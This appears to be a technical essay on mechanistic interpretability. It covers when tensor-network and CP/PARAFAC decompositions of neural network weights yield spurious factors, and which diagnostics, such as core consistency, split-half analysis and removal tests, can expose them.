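Cutting one connection in a loop does not separate the network, so the argument fails for networks with loops. *On the Geometry of Tensor Network States* (Landsberg, Qi and Ye, 2011) showed that a sequence of tensors that a looped network can represent may converge to a tensor that it cannot. The paper's main example is a triangle of three tensors, each joined to the other two and with one outer index. When the connections have dimension two and the outer indices have size four, the triangle can compute trace(PQR) for three 2×2 matrices P, Q and R. Everything else it can represent comes from first applying a linear map to each of P, Q and R.

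Split P and Q into diagonal parts P₀ and Q₀ and off-diagonal parts P₁ and Q₁. Split R the other way, so that R₀ is off-diagonal and R₁ is diagonal. For every t above zero, the triangle can represent

trace[(P₀ + tP₁)(Q₀ + tQ₁)(R₀ + tR₁)]/t.

Since P₀Q₀ is diagonal and R₀ has zeros on its diagonal, trace(P₀Q₀R₀) is zero, and the expression has a finite limit as t shrinks:

trace(P₀Q₀R₁) + trace(P₀Q₁R₀) + trace(P₁Q₀R₀)

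The triangle cannot represent this limit. The limit depends on every entry of P, Q and R, so a triangle could represent it only if it were trace(PQR) in other coordinates. But the limit has a 12-dimensional family of symmetries, while trace(PQR) has an 11-dimensional one. An optimiser fitting a triangle to the limit could therefore keep reducing its error forever while some weights grew without bound.

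Landsberg and colleagues prove the same for any network containing a loop in which each tensor's outer index is at least as large as the product of the sizes of its connections. However, Barthel and colleagues show that MERA, a looped format from physics, is closed because its definition requires every tensor to be an isometry.

### The wrong wiring diagram

A best fit always exists for a tree, but the tree may still be the wrong one. Suppose a network receives four vectors p, q, r and s with ten entries each, and computes

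(Σ_i α_i p_i q_i)(Σ_j β_j r_j s_j).

It combines p with q and r with s, then multiplies the two results. A tree with this wiring needs one direction at each of its two connections to the root. If the analyst instead assumes a tree that combines p with r and q with s, each connection needs 100 directions, one for every product p_i r_j or q_i s_j.

The second tree still reproduces the function exactly. If the strengths α_iβ_j all differ in size, its canonical directions are unique, but all are spurious because the neural network never multiplies p_i by r_j. If the strengths are nearly equal, keeping ten directions preserves only about 10% of the squared norm. An unexpectedly high number of directions can therefore be a warning sign. Barthel and colleagues similarly note that approximating a physical system well with few directions requires a tensor network whose shape matches the system's correlations.

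A connection that skips a layer causes a different error. Suppose a network's second layer receives the original input x₃ directly and multiplies it by x₁x₂. In a strict stack, x₃ can reach the second layer only through the first, as the product of x₃ and the constant 1. An exact fit would therefore include a first-layer copying step for x₃ that the real network doesn't have. The SVHN network has no connections that skip layers, so its many products with the constant are real operations.

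A third possible error comes from reusing an intermediate value, which a tree has to compute again for each use. χ-nets keep the copies identical, but a general tree fit could simplify each copy differently and make one variable look like two.

### Bilinear transformers with residual connections

Each layer in a transformer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it, so later layers can use any earlier result directly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 connections between the parts of a small transformer with two attention blocks. A chain of the same parts would have five.

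For two bilinear layers A and B with residual connections, expanding the formula and symmetrising B gives

x + A(x,x) + B(x,x) + 2B(x, A(x,x)) + B(A(x,x), A(x,x)).

This is a sum of five trees with different shapes. Three layers give 20 trees and four give 230. The function's quadratic part contains only the sum A + B, so an analyst could not tell from that part alone which layer performed a given step.

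CompInterp, an online tutorial from the project behind χ-nets, recommends treating residual connections as a sum of compatible networks. The alternative, putting the direct route into each layer's tensor as a product with the constant, restores a single tree but also the artificial copying steps.

Residual connections remove most of the gauge freedom, because if we changed coordinates at only one layer, the direct route around that layer would no longer be a simple addition. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that a residual stream fixes the coordinates when the input and output coordinates have their own meaning. ODT chooses new coordinates at every connection, so applying it to a residual network would turn each direct route into a matrix between two sets of directions, and the same variable could be represented differently from layer to layer.

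Work on such transformers is at an early stage. In an August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues counted only three substantive works that use tensors to interpret language models. CompInterp (2025) described extending its methods to transformers as under way. In 2026 Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replacing softmax in its attention layers with products. They compared 101 checkpoints as whole functions and found sharp transitions during training that other measures blurred. This comparison does not identify any steps inside the network, and they name comparing individual paths as a natural next step.

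*TensorLens* (2026) includes residual connections, attention and normalisation in a single four-index tensor for an ordinary transformer. But the tensor depends on the input, so its factors would describe how the model processes one text rather than a fixed set of steps in the weights.

Seeing the connections between layers does not settle which ones matter either. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies transformers in which every layer has explicit learned weights on the outputs of earlier layers. Three groups of these connections had strong effects in causal tests. A fourth group had considerable weight but no detectable causal role, so an analyst who truncated by weight would have kept it.

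## Tests that can expose a spurious factor

Chemists also use CP decompositions, which they call PARAFAC (parallel factor analysis), and they can check the factors against substances they mixed themselves. They apply the method mostly to fluorescence. An instrument shines light of one wavelength on a sample and records how brightly the sample glows at other wavelengths, then repeats this for many excitation wavelengths and samples. The readings form a tensor indexed by sample, excitation wavelength and emission wavelength.

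*Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC* (Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues, 2013) gives the conditions under which a rank-one term has a physical meaning. The total signal must be the sum of the signals from the different substances. Each substance must have fixed spectra, and its signal must grow in proportion to its concentration. No two substances may have identical spectra or concentrations that always vary together. Each substance then contributes one term, made of its concentrations in the samples, its excitation spectrum and its emission spectrum. When data depart far from these conditions, the components are "neither physically nor chemically meaningful".

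### Components that match no substance

A standard test case is a set of samples that Rasmus Bro published in 1997, each a mixture of three amino acids. The *Core consistency* tutorial for TLViz, a software package that checks tensor decompositions, fits these data with one to five components. With only three substances in the samples, a four-component fit has one component too many. The extra component models noise, but the software returns it as two spectra and a list of concentrations, like the others.

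Scattered light causes a different problem. Some light bounces off the sample and reaches the detector with its wavelength unchanged, forming a diagonal ridge in a table of excitation against emission wavelengths. A ridge of equal strength across n wavelengths is an n × n identity matrix, so reproducing it takes n rank-one terms. If the ridge has the same shape in every sample, all these terms share one sample vector. Kruskal's condition then fails, and the ridge can be split into rank-one terms in many ways.

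*Variability of Bile Baseline Excitation-emission Fluorescence of Two Tropical Freshwater Fish Species* warns that PARAFAC cannot distinguish scattering from fluorescence, so scattering inflates the number of components. The researchers removed four bands of scattered light before fitting the model. Murphy and colleagues recommend removing such bands or filling them in from the readings on either side.

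Samples also absorb some of the light entering or leaving them, so doubling the concentration less than doubles the signal. In a survey of 554 Swedish lakes that Murphy and colleagues cite, over 97% needed a correction for this at 250 nanometres. Chemists can correct for it because they can measure the absorption separately, but interpretability researchers usually have no such independent measurement.

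### Core consistency

Bro and Kiers (2003), in *A new efficient method for determining the number of components in PARAFAC models*, proposed a check on the assumed form. It keeps the fitted vectors but allows every combination of them, so that the concentrations from one component can go with the excitation spectrum from another and the emission spectrum from a third. With r components there are r³ combinations. Their best coefficients form an array G, called the core. If the CP form is right, the new combinations add nothing, and G equals the array I with ones on its main diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The core consistency is

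100 (1 − ‖G − I‖²/r).

For the amino acids, TLViz reports a core consistency of 99.8 with three components and below 0 with four. But one and two components also score highly, so Bro and Kiers advise choosing the largest number that still scores well.

A high score alone therefore proves little. With one component, the core is a single number that the least-squares fit has set to 1, so the score is 100 for any data, and the merged factor between features a and b would also score 100.

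It is also unclear how low a score is acceptable. *Detection and Quantification of Bisphenol A in Surface Water* uses four components, after fits with one to five scored 100, 100, 100, 67 and below 0. A threshold of 67 would also accept fits to the layer with outputs u² and 2uv, which has no best two-term fit. Fits using the squares of u + δv and u − δv score exactly 75 for every δ. The residual shrinks as δ does, but the two directions also become more nearly parallel, so the residual written in terms of them always gives eight core entries of size ¼.

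Core consistency works less well with the hundreds of terms that a decomposition of weights may need. TLViz notes that small off-diagonal entries can add up when there are many components. If the entries of G differ from those of I by a typical amount ε, the score for r terms is about 100(1 − r²ε²). With three terms, errors of about 0.33 bring the score to zero, but with 512 terms, errors of about 0.002 are enough. If there are more terms than dimensions, the data no longer determine the core.

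Very noisy data can also lower the score of a correct model. *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?* (Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan, 2023) raises this concern for food and drinks, which contain many fluorescent compounds. *Resampling as a Robust Measure of Model Complexity in PARAFAC Models* (2024) concludes that core consistency seems to underestimate the number of components when their concentrations vary together.

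### Split-half analysis

Another common check, split-half analysis, is to divide the samples into two halves, fit each half separately and compare the spectra. Two correct fits should give the same spectra, and chemists often require a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A component that models noise will usually fail, because the noise differs between the halves. But a correct component can also fail if the optimiser gets stuck in a poor solution for one half. Split-half analysis also appears to underestimate the number of components, which the 2024 resampling paper attributes to such local minima.

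A bilinear layer has no samples to split, but an analyst could split its outputs into two groups instead, decompose each group separately and compare the input directions. This exposes a mixture of features only if its proportions differ between the two groups. Suppose the layer squares features a and b, which are 60° apart, and the analyst fits one term to each group. If both features contribute equally to every output, both fits return the bisector and the mixture goes undetected. If a is twice as strong as b in one group and half as strong in the other, the fitted directions are 30° apart. Their cosine similarity is then 0.87, so the decomposition fails the test.

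### Testing factors in weights

The table shows which tests would expose three examples of spurious factors from earlier sections: the merged factor from fitting one term to two features with cosine 0.9, the eigenvectors of aaᵀ + bbᵀ, and the products that a penalty selects within a plane for modular addition.

| Test | Merged factor | Eigenvectors | Products within a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting points | No | No | Only if the penalty leaves ties |
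| One more term | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another metric | Sometimes | No | No |
| Another constraint or penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Structure in the residual | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with random weights | No | No | No |
| Inputs outside the fitting distribution | Yes | No | No |

Repeating a fit from new starting points tests the optimiser but not the assumed form. Other choices can matter far more. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found this for circuits, which are sets of connections that are supposed to explain a behaviour. Mahale varied seven choices, with every option taken from a published method, in an analysis of how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a claim about where and how widely the model does this, and pairs of these claims disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim placed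 the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement to 59%, but fixing the random seed, which here selected the prompts, reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Changing the metric moves the merged factor only if the new metric weights errors in a and b differently, and it has no effect on an exact fit. For exact fits, changing the constraint is more useful. If we no longer require the vectors to be perpendicular, aaᵀ + bbᵀ has infinitely many exact decompositions, so that requirement must have selected the eigenvectors.

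Even a small residual can show that terms are missing. At cosine 0.9, the merged factor leaves only 0.8% of the squared norm in the residual. But if we flatten the residual into a matrix, a single direction accounts for two thirds of its squared norm, compared with about 0.2% for pure noise in a tensor with 512 entries per index. Many small missing features could still look like noise, though, and an exact fit leaves no residual to test.

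Running a method on random weights measures how much structure it finds where there is none. In a random symmetric 512 × 512 matrix, the top eigenvector accounts for about 0.8% of the squared norm. In aaᵀ + bbᵀ, with the features a and b at 60°, their bisector is the top eigenvector and accounts for 90%. This comparison shows that the bisector isn't noise, but it can't show that the bisector is a mixture of a and b.

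The random circuits used as a baseline also have to be the same size as the real ones. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, claims from real circuits disagreed more often than claims from random ones (73% against 68%). But large random circuits touch every part of the model and all produce the same claim. Among circuits of the same size, claims from real circuits disagreed less often (27% against 42%).

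Testing on unusual inputs can also expose a wrong activation function, as with the quadratic that gave 4.4 where a ReLU unit gave 0. An exact decomposition passes this test because it agrees with the layer on every input.

Removing a factor from a single layer is a weak test on its own. The layer's output is the sum of its terms, so removing a term changes the output by exactly that term's contribution, whether or not the term is a real step in the computation. The test is informative only if the prediction is based on something other than this sum, such as a claim about what the factor means or how later layers use it. In the 60° example, an analyst who labelled the bisector "feature a" would predict that removing it leaves the response to b intact, and that prediction would be badly wrong.

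### Removing pieces in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. Algebra alone does not determine the pieces, so they build a removal test into the decomposition. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each position in a text, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, must have little effect on the model's output. Of about 10,000 pieces in use, the model needs an average of 205 at each position.

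Removing all the unneeded components together would be too weak a test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every training text. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text, and the method marks all the others as unneeded there. Keeping only the needed component gives perfect results, but the components form a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. This decomposition fails if some unneeded components stay switched on, because they interfere with the output.

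The same requirement can separate factors that give identical outputs. Consider aaᵀ + bbᵀ again, with a and b at 60°, and an input of length 1 in their plane that contains none of feature b. The output is 0.75 and comes entirely from a, so removing the term for b has no effect. In the eigenvector version, each eigenvector contributes 0.375, so neither can be removed. The true features therefore need fewer pieces per input if inputs often contain one feature without the other. But if inputs usually lie along one eigenvector or the other, the requirement would favour the eigenvectors.

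Bushnaq and colleagues can't check every combination of pieces to remove, so they use gradient ascent to search for harmful ones. After 20 search steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so removing the wrong combination of supposedly unneeded pieces can drastically change the output. They don't want to require complete robustness, because the tiny effects of many unused pieces can add up even in decompositions they consider valid. They have no settled rule for how much robustness is enough.

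The reconstruction is also incomplete. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss the original model had about 12% of the way through its training.

### Choosing the number of terms

Statisticians face a similar choice with mixture models, which describe data as coming from several groups, each with a distribution of an assumed shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied Bayesian methods that infer the number of groups. If the assumed shape is exactly right, these methods settle on the true number as the data grow. Cai and colleagues proved that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the probability these methods assign to any fixed number of groups can instead go to zero.

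The theorem assumes that the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, but that such mixtures can come arbitrarily close to it. It also assumes regularity conditions, which Gaussian groups satisfy. The proof first shows that the estimated distribution approaches the true one. It then shows that mixtures of at most k groups cannot come arbitrarily close to the true distribution, because their limit would also be a mixture of at most k groups. So for any k, the estimated number of groups exceeds k once there are enough data. White's estimate instead converges to the closest wrong model, because the number of parameters is fixed.

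In simulations, the number of groups kept growing as data were added, even when 99% of the data came from two Gaussians and only 1% from a distribution of another shape. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in gene activity from 3,008 mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the method found the accepted number of cell types, but with more cells it found more groups. Capping the number of groups doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then typically settles at the cap.

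The analogy with weights is limited because a trained layer doesn't produce more data. The closest equivalent is to demand a smaller error. With the wrong form, an analyst may have to keep adding terms as the allowed error shrinks, but a bilinear layer never needs more terms than it has hidden units. When quadratic formulas are fitted to a ReLU network, adding terms stops helping once the fit reaches the best quadratic, because no sum of squares can match a ReLU unit exactly.

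Transcoders, which are shallow networks that imitate parts of a model, are a closer parallel. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave per-layer transcoders more units, they used almost all of them, much like mixture models that settle at the maximum number of components. In a transcoder with about 4,000 units, 57% of the units had more than one match in a version with about 32,000, which suggests that the larger version had split them. The researchers' own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even when they increased its capacity eightfold. Only 2.7% of its pieces had more than one match in the largest version, but partly because pieces from different versions were seldom similar at all.

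An analyst can therefore refit at several tolerances and check whether the number of terms levels off as the tolerance shrinks. In the earlier simulation with twelve true terms, ten terms would have been enough at a tolerance of 0.1% of the squared norm. A much smaller tolerance would have required twelve, and reducing it further would not have required more.

### A network with 100 functions and 50 neurons

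Sometimes researchers are wrong about what the network was trained to do. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. It did better than a network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. They decomposed its weights with a forerunner of Bushnaq and colleagues' method and reported that this separated the computations into components for individual inputs.

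Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another reason for the network's success. The network represented its inputs as random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a direct route carried them around the neurons. Each input therefore leaked slightly into the outputs for other inputs, and the neurons had to correct the leaks. Their real task was

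ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections.

A network that computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the others has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With M set to zero, the trained network did no better than this on sparse inputs. A network trained with the leaks also returned to this loss as soon as Bhagat and colleagues continued its training without them. The advantage over this baseline grew with the size of M, up to a point, and the neurons mostly used the 50 directions that mattered most in M.

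Bhagat and colleagues did not repeat the decomposition, so it is unknown whether its components were spurious. The network responded to all 100 inputs at roughly 70% of the correct strength, so one component per input may be a fair description of its weights. But it could not be seen from the components that the network's advantage came from the leaks. Bhagat and colleagues discovered this by changing the task and retraining, which none of the tests in the table does.

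A later version does seem to compute all 100 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct route, so that M was zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors much more heavily, including those that come from ignoring half the functions. The network learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than if it had ignored half. When trained on squared error, the network still ignored half.

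Each input activates its own group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 groups. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations to another input's group of the same size. The strongest output then always belonged to the second input. A network built by hand with different groups and only three adjustable numbers had a loss 12% higher than the trained one, so the exact groups mattered little.

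A good decomposition of this network should find 100 overlapping groups. Listing the 50 hidden neurons would be wrong, because they are not the steps of the computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network to test whether decomposition methods find the known groups.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the field's usual tests. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could do this perfectly alone, and an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates. They also searched the network for places where either of two candidate algorithms might run, and found 159 where changing the algorithm's variables always had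 the same effect as changing the matching neurons.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a network. If the goal is to find *the* mechanism, they argue that the usual tests are not enough, and neither is choosing the simplest explanation. They suggest, among other things, requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. An exact decomposition of weights meets this requirement because it leaves nothing out. But its uniqueness still depends on the assumed form, as the eigenvectors of aaᵀ + bbᵀ show.

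Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the shortest description whose error stays within a stated tolerance. Their measure of length includes the pieces, the connections between them and the effort of interpreting the pieces. A more compact decomposition is therefore better only if it shortens the description of the pieces and connections by more than it adds to the effort of interpretation. They also caution that mathematical simplicity does not guarantee human understanding.

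Their rule makes the trade-off explicit, but the number of factors still depends on the tolerance. For the two features with cosine 0.9, a tolerance of 1% of the squared norm allows a single factor, so the shortest description is the spurious merged one. At 0.5%, the rule requires two factors and recovers a and b. For aaᵀ + bbᵀ, the features and the eigenvectors both give exact descriptions with two squares, so counting terms does not distinguish them.

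Bushnaq and colleagues compared decompositions from different random seeds by matching each component's input and output vectors to the most similar ones in the other run. The average similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before the decomposition was trained. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, but they split features as they grew, so they do better than the decomposition on agreement between runs and worse on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct set of components. They think many different sets may be equally faithful to the network, and they give faithfulness more weight than agreement between runs.
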